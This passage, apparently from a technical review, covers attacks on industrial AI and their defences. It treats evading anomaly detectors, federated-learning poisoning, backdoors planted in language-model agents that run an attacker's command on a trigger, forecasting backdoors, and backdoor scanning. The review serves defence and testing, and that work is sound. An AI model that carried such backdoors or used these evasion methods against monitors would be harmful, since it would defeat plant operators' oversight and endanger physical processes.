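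In both studies the attacker could send the detector one value and the PLC another. Evasion is much harder when both receive the same value. An intruder who wants a tank to overflow must send the PLC a low level reading, or the PLC will close the inlet valve. If the detector receives the same reading, it will detect a mismatch between the level and the flows. Zizzo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attacker could not control the detector's feed separately. The researchers found no effective attack, even though the attacker knew the detector and all future states of the plant.

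### Fourteen detectors and a black-box attacker

In more recent studies, the attacker needs to know less. Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues tested 14 detectors on SWaT and BATADAL in *FEVA-ICS*, a benchmark presented in June 2026. Their attacker doesn't know the type of model or how it prepares its data, but can see whether a given input sets off an alarm.

The main attack, CorrShift, shifts each sensor's readings up or down by a constant amount, typically 1% of the sensor's range, over a stretch of data (60 readings for SWaT). Sensors that normally rise and fall together shift in the same direction. The program tries one such pattern for each sensor and keeps the one that causes the most errors. It can change all the sensor readings but not the on/off states of pumps and valves. It keeps every value within the sensor's valid range, but it approximates the physics by correlations alone.

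Ghosh and colleagues altered normal readings as well as readings taken during attacks, because many false alarms can also help an intruder. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it is a poor measure of concealment. The table separates the two for five of the SWaT detectors. The shares of normal readings flagged are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Detector | Attack readings caught, before → after | Normal readings flagged, before → after |
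|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98% → 0% | 1% → 100% |
| Convolutional network | 99% → 0% | 0.2% → 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 85% → 0% | 16% → 43% |
| SVM | 85% → 100% | 3% → 100% |
| Feedforward network with a smoothing filter | 85% → 98% | 0.5% → 37% |

Recall fell to zero or almost zero for ten of the 14 detectors and fell less sharply for two more. It rose for the SVM and the feedforward network, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as the most robust. The attack failed as concealment against both, but the SVM ended up flagging every reading, and operators would soon switch off such a detector.

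The zeros are surprising because a shift of about 1% made a random forest that was right 98% of the time wrong about every reading. The published pseudocode may partly explain this. It stores the highest number of errors found so far but doesn't reset that number for the next stretch of data. If the released code works the same way, once the detector gets every reading in one stretch wrong, no later stretch can produce more errors, and the program copies the successful stretch over all the others. That would be closer to a replay than to a small shift, and it would overwrite the pump and valve states that the attack is supposed to leave unchanged.

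In its other, weaker attacks, the team trained a neural network to imitate each detector, used standard methods from image research to create false readings meant to fool the imitation, and tried those readings on the original detector. The six versions of this attack left the random forest's recall at about 0.71.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether false readings made for one detector would fool another. In one test, 12.14% of a convolutional network's answers were wrong, which they count as a failure to transfer. But that is also the share of attack readings in the SWaT data, so the network most likely missed every attack and raised no false alarms, which is what an intruder would want.

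CorrShift needs a lot of feedback from the detector, and each failed attempt might set off an alarm on the operator's screen. Erba and colleagues ruled out queries for their own black-box attacker for this reason. An intruder could practise on a stolen copy of the detector, but would then have far more than black-box access. CorrShift's attacker also sits between the sensors and the PLCs, so the controllers in a running plant would react to the false readings. Recorded data can't show that reaction.

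### Timing and electrical data

Some detectors monitor network traffic instead of the physical process. They commonly divide time into windows and calculate statistics for each one. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes an attacker who alters only the timing of packets.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a ten-second window contains more than 100 messages, and an attack sends 104 in one window and 80 in the next. If the attacker delays six messages slightly, the counts become 98 and 86 and there is no alarm. The messages and their order stay the same, so the attacker doesn't have to make any readings consistent with each other. The attacker only needs to control the attack's own transmissions and estimate where the windows begin and end, without any queries or a recording of normal traffic.

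Ennaji and colleagues tested a timing attack on two industrial datasets and three types of model. Detection got worse for traffic with enough packets to move between windows, but hardly changed for other categories. A query-based attack succeeded more often but needed many queries for each window. The timing attack could therefore help an intruder whose traffic is heavy, but it wouldn't hide a false tank level from a detector that monitors the process itself.

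A plant can also monitor its electricity use for signs of attack. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, simulated water chlorination and recorded eight variables, including the voltage and current of two pumps. They attacked logistic regression and neural networks with two methods from image research, one of which changes as few variables as possible. They report that attacks could evade detection, although some models resisted better than others. Neither method by itself checks that a pump's current still matches its flow, so an intruder in a real plant would also have to keep such readings consistent.

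### Altered settings and weights

Someone who can edit the detector can silence it by raising the threshold or changing other settings, so they don't need to make false readings agree with physics.

Suppose a detector averages its error over five minutes and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 1. The error is normally 0.2, and an attack raises it to 20 for two minutes. The average is then (2 × 20 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ 5, or about 8, and the alarm sounds. If someone has changed the averaging period to an hour, the average is (2 × 20 + 58 × 0.2) ÷ 60, or about 0.86, and the alarm does not sound. The weights and threshold are unchanged, so an integrity check that covered only those would miss the change.

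Changing a detector's weights can disable it more selectively. For example, a detector might add half the error in a tank's level to half the error in its flow. If an intruder sets the weight for level to zero, the detector no longer responds to false levels but still responds to flow faults. An engineer who tested it with a flow fault would see an alarm and might conclude that it was working.

Researchers seem to have studied changes to a finished model less than poisoning and evasion. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies and sorts attacks on industrial AI into poisoning, evasion and extraction (copying a model through queries), with no separate class for such changes.

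More experiments on simple tampering might add little, because anyone who can raise the threshold can obviously stop the detector from raising alarms. It would be more useful to know who can write to the model and its settings, and how long a change would go unnoticed. Selective changes to weights deserve more study because it is harder to predict which tests would reveal them.

### One bad update among ten sites

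In federated learning, a central server averages the weight changes sent by the sites, applies the average to the model and sends the new model back to every site. The sites' records stay on site, but each site gains some influence over every other site's model.

Suppose ten pumping stations share a detector in which one weight is 2.00. Nine stations each send a change of +0.10, and an intruder controls the tenth.

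| Change sent by the tenth station | Average of all ten | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10, like the others | +0.10 | 2.10 |
| −0.10 | +0.08 | 2.08 |
| −10.90 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging divides the tenth station's influence by ten, so an update of ordinary size has little effect even if it points the wrong way. But plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update. To make the average equal a chosen value t, the intruder sends 10t − 0.90, where 0.90 is the sum of the other nine changes. The intruder doesn't need the exact sum and can estimate it from earlier rounds.

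Unlike a tank level, which has a physical maximum, a model weight can be almost any number. An update 109 times as large as the others should still be easy to spot if the server inspects each update, and robust averaging would reduce its effect. Some systems encrypt the individual updates so that the server sees only their total, which makes inspection harder.

The intruder may not need a large update. Many systems give more influence to sites with more data. If nine stations have 1,000 records each and the intruder reports 91,000 for the tenth, the tenth station receives 91% of the weight in the average. Its change of −0.10 then produces an average of about −0.08 instead of +0.08.

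This calculation shows a weakness of plain averaging, but it can't predict how many faults or attacks a real detector would then miss. That number depends on the model and on how much the sites differ. If ten stations had different pumps, their legitimate updates would vary widely, and a malicious one would be harder to detect.

### Explanations as an aid to attackers

An explanation of a model's output shows which inputs influenced it most. It might attribute 70% of an alarm to a tank's level sensor, 20% to a flow meter and 10% to a pump. This would tell an operator to check the tank, but it would also show an attacker that the level sensor is the first input to falsify.

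Sánchez Collado's dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (2026), investigated this danger in testbeds for digitally monitored electricity networks. The targets included intrusion detectors, models that recognise power-quality problems and industrial vision systems. Sánchez Collado concludes that explanations reduce an attacker's uncertainty, help the attacker choose which inputs to change, and make poisoning more efficient and models easier to copy.

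Erba's white-box attack is consistent with this. At each step, the attacker looked for the sensor with the highest reconstruction error. A screen that listed those errors as an explanation would give the same information to someone who knew nothing else about the detector.

CISA and its partner agencies nevertheless advise owners to use explainable models so operators can check the outputs. Their advice is based on expert judgement about what operators need, whereas the dissertation reports experiments with attackers who can exploit explanations. Both can be right, because an operator who sees that a failure warning depends mostly on a sensor known to be faulty can reasonably question it, and an intruder could use the same screen to plan an attack.

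Restricting access to explanations therefore resolves much of the conflict. A plant could show them on the control-room screen but leave them out of the API's replies to the vendor and other outside users. This may be hard to maintain. Sánchez Collado notes that regulation is pushing operators towards explainability and that external auditors and system integrators may also gain access. The restriction also would not stop an intruder on an operator's workstation from seeing the explanations.

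Restrictions also can't stop an attacker from building an imitation of the model and studying that. The simplest imitation that Ghosh and colleagues trained agreed with nine of their 14 detectors more than 95% of the time. Training it required similar data and the detector's answers, so hiding the explanations would still make the attacker's work harder.

Denying operators explanations altogether would do more harm than good. But owners shouldn't count on explanations to reveal evasion, since an operator is unlikely to examine the explanation for a detector's output when no alarm has sounded.

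### How often attackers have this access

Zizzo and colleagues hid 23 of the 24 attacks (96%) that their 12-sensor detector had caught, but they gave the attacker all the access needed before the experiment began. If one intruder in 50 could obtain the same access, about 2% of intruders would be able to hide a typical attack. If half could, the figure would be 48%. No experiment in which researchers grant the access themselves can show which figure is closer to the truth.

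Experiments are better at showing which kind of access matters most. In Erba's WADI results, an attacker who controlled one PLC's sensors and knew the detector cut recall to 0.12. When the attacker didn't know the detector, recall was 0.36, or 0.45 if the attacker could read only that PLC's sensors. Keeping the detector's details secret therefore seems worthwhile, but even then the detector missed more than half of the attack readings. Authenticating sensor readings would probably help more, and a plant that can't do this for every sensor could start with the ones that hide the most attacks when falsified.

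## Adversarial testing of third-party models and supply-chain planning AI

In most of the evasion and poisoning experiments, the attacker had access to a plant's data or model. A model's supplier already has this access, as does anyone who breaches the supplier, so buyers have good reason to test a model before they rely on it.

"Supply-chain AI" can mean a model that a plant obtains from outside, along with the data and software behind it. It can also mean a model that plans a supply chain, for example by forecasting demand or deciding how much stock to order. A demand forecaster bought from a vendor is both, so it needs the tests for third-party models and a test of its effect on orders.

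### Six components from outside

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on third-party AI in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Agencies from seven other countries co-signed it, and New Zealand's NCSC issued it as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The guidance divides the AI supply chain into six components. The table applies them, with illustrative figures, to a hypothetical foundry that buys a model to examine photographs of castings and reject the cracked ones.

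| Component | In the foundry's system | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Photographs of castings, labelled by a contractor | The contractor labelled some cracked castings as sound |
| Model | A public image network that the vendor trained further on castings | The public network contains a backdoor |
| Software | Libraries that load the model and resize the photographs | A library has a serious flaw, or is a malicious package with a similar name |
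| Infrastructure | The vendor's training servers | An intruder swaps the model before release |
| Hardware | The computer beside the camera and its AI chip | Someone has altered the chip's driver |
| Services | Cloud hosting and remote support | The provider's weak security exposes the model |

The agencies tell organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and test it before moving it to internal ones. For models, they recommend checks on arrival and tests of each version before approval. It makes sense to quarantine models as well, because a model file can contain code that runs when someone opens it.

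### An acceptance test

The foundry first finds out where the model came from and what it contains. It asks for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which should list the sources of the training data and the model's known limitations, and a software bill of materials, which covers the libraries. Both documents are only the vendor's account, but they help the foundry decide what to test. If all the training photographs show iron castings, for example, the foundry should test the model on plenty of aluminium ones. If the vendor doesn't know what data went into the public network, it should state this in the AIBOM.

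Next, the foundry verifies the digital signature. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that such checks don't cover changes made before publication.

The foundry then inspects the file without loading it, because some file formats can store code along with the model's weights, and loading the file runs that code. An attacker can also put code in the installation script or in the program that prepares the photographs. The agencies recommend using formats that hold only weights and loading options that reject anything else, and say these rarely have significant downsides. Scanners can look for malware hidden in the weights, but the agencies warn that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work.

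The foundry runs the model only after these checks, on a computer with no connection to the plant or the internet. Testers log every attempt to contact another machine, start a program or write a file. Inspection should rarely require any of these, so one unexplained attempt is enough to stop the test. Testers can also set the computer's clock forward to check whether the model or its software behaves differently after a certain date.

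Testing with normal inputs requires castings that the foundry has graded itself, perhaps by X-ray, and that the vendor has never seen. The agencies note that a comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data. Testing with hostile inputs might start with poor lighting, oil stains and a smeared lens, and then move on to photographs altered to hide a crack.

Searching for triggers is harder. Suppose the trigger is a single ink mark, and testers consider 400 positions, eight colours and ten shapes. They can paste each of the 32,000 combinations onto its own copy of a photograph of a cracked casting and, at ten images a second, test them all in less than an hour. If the trigger is a pair of such marks, there are about 512 million combinations, and the same test would take about 19 months. Backdoor scanners try to shorten the search by analysing the model. Testers should also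 try possible triggers that ordinarily appear in the plant, such as customers' logos, batch labels and the foundry's own name.

Finally, the foundry records the file's hash, the software versions, the test castings and every result. The agencies advise organisations to keep a registry of approved model versions, and to verify and test each new version before using it. After an update, testers should compare the old and new models' results casting by casting. Both models might misgrade 20 of 1,000 castings, but if the 20 that the new model misgrades are all cracked castings from the same mould, testers need to find out why.

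If the vendor hosts the model and the foundry only sends it photographs, the foundry can't inspect the model file or isolate the model, but it can still test the model's behaviour. It should also send the same photographs every day to check whether the model has changed, because the vendor could replace it without telling anyone.

### Contract terms

Much of this test depends on the vendor's cooperation, which is easiest to obtain before the buyer signs a contract. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. It suggests terms that limit the vendor's use of the buyer's data for training, specify separate cloud storage, grant audit rights, require continuity of service and divide security responsibilities.

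The foundry's acceptance test suggests some additional terms:

| Term | Why the foundry needs it |
|---|---|
| Signed, weights-only files, with a new AIBOM for every release | Staff can check a release before opening it |
| Notice of every update, and the right to refuse it | A new model can't go into use untested |
| The right to keep and run the last approved version | The foundry can go back to it if an update fails |
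| Permission for adversarial testing, with a test copy if the vendor hosts the model | Testers don't have to attack the live service |
| The same duties for the vendor's own suppliers | The public network or the labelling contractor may be the source of a problem |

The last term may be hard to get, because there may be nobody accountable for a free public model. A vendor could then meet every other term and still unknowingly deliver a backdoor.

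### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose the model examines 300 cracked castings and rejects them all. If it wrongly passes a share p of such castings, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For any large test without failures, this bound is approximately 3 ÷ n.

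This bound applies only to castings like those tested. The castings must also be independent, so ten photographs each of 30 castings don't count as 300 tests. Choosing the wrong castings can make the result almost worthless, as the second row shows.

| Test | 95% upper bound on the share of cracked castings passed |
|---|---|
| 300 cracked castings, none passed | 1.0% |
| 300 castings straight from the line, of which six are cracked; none of the six passed | 39% |
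| 300 cracked castings, one passed | 1.6% |
| 3,000 cracked castings, none passed | 0.1% |
| No cracked castings with the trigger | None; the model could pass all of them |

A trigger is unlikely to appear in the test set by chance. If one casting in 10,000 carries the trigger mark, there is a 97% chance that none of the 300 test castings will have it.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. The researchers trained language models to operate a computer by typing commands, and planted a backdoor that made the models run an attacker's program. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary requests. A buyer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to reject them.

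### The 250-document study

The less poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor, the more easily one could enter a vendor's model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, measuring size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns. They gave the larger models more training text, as developers usually do, and measured it in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

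| Parameters | Training text, at 20 tokens per parameter | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models in total.

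The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the average length used here. Publishing that many documents on the web and getting them into a training set would take considerable resources, but one person could do it with 250.

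Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned finished models, that is, trained them further for a particular purpose. In one test, they taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success. A firm that fine-tunes a bought-in assistant on its maintenance manuals may therefore not be able to dilute a few malicious manuals by adding more genuine ones.

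Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that operators would notice quickly, and the study left open whether more complex behaviours would need more documents. It also didn't test whether backdoors planted during initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

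### Later experiments on language models

Hu and colleagues studied both questions. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then gave them three stages of clean training. They tested two triggers, a rare string of symbols and an ordinary file path containing a company's name. The table shows the share of requests containing the trigger for which the finished model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

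| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A harder backdoor can therefore survive clean training. The file path is the more worrying trigger for a plant because the plant's own computers could supply it without further action by the attacker. The trigger also worked with paths that hadn't appeared in the poisoned documents.

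But this behaviour needed far more than 250 documents to work well. The poisoned 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the rare string triggered the behaviour on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Even a tester who knew the string would need about 213 requests, each tried 32 times, for a 95% chance of seeing that backdoor work.

All the models in the experiment trained on the same amount of text, so it can't separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their share of the training text. It does suggest that the figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour and is not a general threshold.

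Other experiments disagree about the effect of model size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters, small add-on files that change how a model behaves. A backdoor worked reliably with 15 poisoned examples in a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 23 in one with 1.5 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poisoned comments to make models favour one entity over another. Here, by contrast, fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but under 15% in the two largest. The results might differ because these models were smaller, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, or because the poison shifted a general preference instead of linking a command to a trigger.

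The share of poisoned text does seem to matter if the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of general quality grew approximately as

C × (poisoned share)ᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They didn't test backdoors, so this doesn't contradict the 250-document result. A backdoor can be learned from a few documents that all teach the same rule, while general damage has to compete with all the clean text.

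None of these later studies repeats the original experiment, but together they make it unwise to rely on either the size of a vendor's training set or further clean training for protection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that fine-tuning a model before use can help reduce some poisoning. This is consistent with *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), in which the first stage of clean fine-tuning weakened backdoors the most but some attacks still worked after the last stage. For an assistant that can issue commands, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each action before it runs than to try to guarantee clean training data. A plant can apply such checks without knowing the trigger.

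These results also provide little evidence about the small models that monitor sensors. Ozbek and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a single dataset when they tested anomaly detectors, so their test doesn't show whether a larger archive would have diluted the poison.

### False data in supply-chain planning

A planning model takes in sales, stock and delivery records from many organisations, so an attacker may be able to influence it without touching the model. Suppose a wholesaler sells 100 pump seals a week and orders more every week from a supplier that takes two weeks to deliver. Each order has to last until the next one arrives, three weeks from now. The planning system brings the total of seals in stock and on order up to

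3 × weekly forecast + 30,

where 30 is a safety stock. With correct data, the total is 330, and customers will want about 300 in those three weeks.

| False data | Effect on the plan | Seals really available | Result over three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: the forecaster receives figures 20% too low | Demand forecast falls to 80 a week | 270 | 30 short |
| Supplier: records show delivery in one week instead of two | System plans for two weeks instead of three | 230 | 70 short |
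| Logistics: records show a shipment of 100 that doesn't exist | System counts seals that will never arrive | 230 | 70 short |

The false supplier and shipment records cause the larger shortages, although the demand forecast stays correct. A test of forecast accuracy alone would miss both attacks.

A shortage can also corrupt the next forecast, because forecasting methods usually treat recorded sales as demand. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset of fresh-food sales, gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries at 11 a.m. and records 100 sales although customers wanted 200. If the wholesaler were 30 seals short, it would sell only 270 in three weeks, and the forecaster would estimate demand at 90 a week instead of 100. Even after the attacker stopped, the next total would be only 300, which would cover three weeks of actual demand but leave no safety stock.

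### Experiments on forecasting models

An early experiment followed such an attack through to the order. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, considered a supermarket that forecasts weekend sales of one product and orders the amount with the highest expected profit. With true data, it would order 136 units. The attacker falsified three weeks of sales figures and cut the order to 116. (Naveiro describes the goal as a cut of at least 20%, but this is about 15%.)

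The supermarket also ran a monitor that raised an alarm if another model predicted recent sales much better than its own. When the attacker made the smallest changes that would cut the order to 116, the monitor caught them. When the attacker took the monitor into account, the best plan was to gradually lower the sales figures for three successive weekends, which raised no alarm. This resembles the slow poisoning of anomaly detectors. The attacker knew the model, the ordering rule and the true sales in advance, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how easy it would be.

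Two recent studies measure how false forecasts affect energy costs. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, simulated factories that use more electricity when they expect it to be cheap. The attacker knew the price-forecasting model and altered its inputs, such as the expected wind and solar output. One attack pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original value. A second, the mirror attack, tried to make expensive hours look cheap and vice versa.

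The mirror attack caused smaller forecast errors but larger financial losses. A false forecast that adds €30 to the price in every hour hardly changes the schedule, because the cheapest hours are still the cheapest, but one that swaps the cheap and expensive hours makes the factory run during expensive hours. The table gives the mirror attack's results for November 2024. Small changes are up to about a tenth of an input's standard deviation, and large ones are up to about half.

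| Process | Saving from flexible scheduling | Lost with small changes | Lost with large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

With small changes, all four processes kept more than 90% of their savings. Kortmann and Cramer think a person would easily notice larger changes, but they judged this from graphs and did not test it on operators. They also say that a better-designed attack might do more damage. The result is reassuring for this kind of scheduling, where limits on production and storage restrict how much a bad forecast can change the schedule. It may not apply to a wholesaler whose orders follow the forecast directly.

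Backdoors could be more damaging, because the attacker chooses what the forecast will show. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that forecast energy output on simulated local electricity networks. They chose the false forecasts based on the operating costs each would cause. In one task, scheduling power purchases and storage, the backdoored model led to costs 18.5% above the best possible, compared with 1.3% for a clean model. On the 33-point network, the backdoored model's mean squared error on normal inputs was 0.050, close to the clean model's 0.046. Two anomaly detectors did little better than guessing at finding the poisoned data. As in the factory study, the attack that did the most damage didn't produce the largest forecast errors.

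Backdoor attacks on forecasting models have developed quickly. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, traces the first one to a 2024 attack called BackTime. BackTime could control only 12 steps of a forecast, but *BadTime* (2025) extended this to 720, or 30 days of hourly data. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) assumes that the attacker poisons a dataset which a company later uses to train its own private model. Even a wholesaler that built its own forecaster would be exposed to this attack if it trained the model on outside market data.

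Some earlier results may exaggerate the danger of evasion attacks. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) argues that many attacks were inconsistent over time and therefore impractical. A forecasting model uses Monday's sales in its forecasts on Tuesday, Wednesday and later days. An attack that needs a different false figure for Monday in each forecast would fail if the sales database held only one figure for that day.

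### Measuring the effect on orders

Forecast error is a poor guide to damage, so a test of planning AI should continue until the simulated goods arrive. The wholesaler can run a copy of its forecaster and ordering rules on a year of past records, once unaltered and once with false records that a particular account could have entered. Both runs must use the same customer demand and the supplier's real delivery times. Each simulated order must change later stock levels, because replaying the original levels would hide any shortage. The differences between the runs in unmet demand, leftover stock and cost are the effects of the attack.

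A third run with random errors of the same size shows whether the system is vulnerable only to well-designed attacks or to bad data in general. Testers should try both sudden and gradual changes, and note whether the monitor or a planner notices before the first shortage. They should continue the run after the false records stop to see how long orders take to recover. Weeks in which the wholesaler really ran out of stock need special care because their sales records understate demand.

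The firm should decide before testing what counts as a failure. It might require that no single account can cause more than ten units of unmet demand in a month, or change an order by more than 10% without a second person's approval. Naveiro's gradual attack suggests that a limit on weekly changes won't be enough.

The number of seals received minus the number sold should equal the change in the number on the shelf. If an attacker lowers the sales figures only in the forecaster's copy, a comparison with the warehouse's records will expose the difference. If the attacker also understates sales in the warehouse's records by 20 a week for six weeks, those records will show 120 more seals than are on the shelf, and a stock count will reveal the discrepancy.

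## Methods for detecting poisoning and tampering

Methods for detecting poisoning and tampering compare data, a model or its outputs with a reference. A stock count similarly checks sales records against the goods on the shelf, and it exposes false records because someone who can edit a database usually can't move the goods. Detection fails if the attacker has changed the reference too, or if the reference was wrong from the start.

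### Hashes, signatures and provenance logs

A plant can hash its training data at export and again just before training, then compare the two hashes. An attacker who can write to the folder where the data and its hash are stored could replace both, so the plant needs a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies advise owners to sign the original data and have anyone who revises it sign the revision. A provenance log, which people can add to but not edit, records every change. If the data fails its signature check before a training run, the team should stop the run and look for the change.

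Suppose a worn pump vibrates at 7 mm/s and an attacker wants the records to show 4 mm/s. The plant signs its historian export at the end of each month.

| Where the attacker makes the change | Does the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| In the sensor or on its cable | No. The historian stores 4, and the plant signs 4 |
| In the historian, before the export | No |
| In the exported file | Yes |
| In the exported file, using an engineer's stolen key | No, but the log shows whose key it was and when the change happened |
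| In the alarm threshold of the trained model | Only if the plant has also signed the model's settings |

Signing each reading as it leaves the sensor would expose the change in the historian, but not the one in the sensor.

Two attacks on public web data show that a hash can reveal only changes made after it was recorded. In split-view poisoning, someone buys an expired web domain that a dataset still links to and replaces the images there. NSA estimates that controlling enough of a dataset for this attack costs roughly $1,000, and in one case $60. A hash that the dataset's curator recorded earlier exposes the swap. In frontrunning poisoning, someone edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. The snapshot still matches its hash because the false text was already there when the hash was recorded.

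Under a modern hashing standard, nobody can feasibly make a changed file match an existing hash. The usual failures are procedural, such as an unsigned settings file or a check that nobody runs. The log is also useful after an attack. If a plant learns that an intruder used a contractor's account for two weeks in March, it can use the log to find the records that account changed, withdraw them and retrain the model.

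### Screening the training data

Screening checks the data values themselves for poisoning, so it can catch some false readings that the plant has signed. The simplest method is to remove outliers. The NSA recommends screening before every training run but gives no test results.

Outlier removal can fail because poisoned data affects the average and standard deviation used to find it. Suppose a sensor's normal readings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone adds false readings of 8. An engineer then calculates the average and standard deviation of all the readings, including the false ones, and removes any reading more than three standard deviations from the average.

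| Share of false readings | Average of all readings | Standard deviation of all readings | Distance of the false readings from the average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.27 | 6.2 standard deviations | Removed |
| 10% | 0.80 | 2.58 | 2.8 standard deviations | Kept |

At 10%, the false readings stretch the standard deviation so much that they hide themselves. More extreme values would hide just as well. If a share p of the readings has the same false value, their distance from the average always stays below

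√((1 − p) ÷ p)

standard deviations, which is 3 when p is 10%. The median barely moves when a tenth of the data is false, and nor does the typical distance from it. A screen based on those two figures would place the false readings about seven deviations out and remove them.

Outlier screens will not catch poison that looks ordinary. The similarity-targeted readings that Ozbek and colleagues injected lay close to the normal average, so a screen would remove them last. But at low poisoning budgets, these readings usually did less harm than randomly chosen ones, so a screen might still remove the most damaging part of a contaminated archive. The study didn't test any screens, so this is only an inference.

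Removing near-duplicates might also help some detectors. KNN accepted attack readings because the contaminated archive held at least five close copies of them. If engineers had reduced each cluster of near-identical records to one, the fifth-nearest reading might have been far away again. Removing duplicates would be less suitable for a detector such as LOF, which relies on how densely the readings are packed.

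Engineers can avoid the masking problem by comparing each new batch with a trusted set that they have checked by hand and stored where the training pipeline can't write to it. They might compare averages, spreads and the correlations between sensors. A small amount of poison can still go unnoticed in a large batch. In the example above, false readings made up 1% of the data and moved the average by only 0.08 standard deviations, which is probably less than many processes vary from week to week. The trusted set also goes out of date as the plant changes, so somebody has to decide which new data to trust.

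Physical consistency checks test data against physical laws, which don't go out of date. If 500 m³ of water enters a tank in a day and 480 m³ leaves, the tank should gain 20 m³. A record that shows no gain is wrong, however normal each number looks. The check's precision depends on the instruments. If both flow meters are accurate to within 1%, the calculated gain could be off by almost 10 m³, so a false level that hides 8 m³ would pass. The check also misses false readings that agree with each other, and it can't be used on data that aren't physical measurements, such as a technician's note that a pump had no fault.

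### Scanning finished models for backdoors

A buyer who has never seen the training data can only examine the finished model. The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models that the programme trained for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. NIST ran the research teams' scanners on its own isolated computers, using models the teams had not seen, which makes the results more trustworthy than those of developers who test their own scanners.

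The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but needs a set of similar models, some clean and some backdoored, to learn what counts as odd. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's outputs to find an input pattern that would produce a particular wrong answer. For a model that inspects castings, the scanner might search for the smallest patch that makes the model pass every cracked casting. If a tiny patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion was more successful overall but takes much more computing.

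The programme measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best trigger-inversion result for each testing round for which the report lists one.

| Type of model | Rounds | Models in each test set | Best AUC |
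|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 100 to 288 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 144 and 185 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Older language-processing models | 5 | 360 to 504 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 2 | 238 and 296 | 1.00 |
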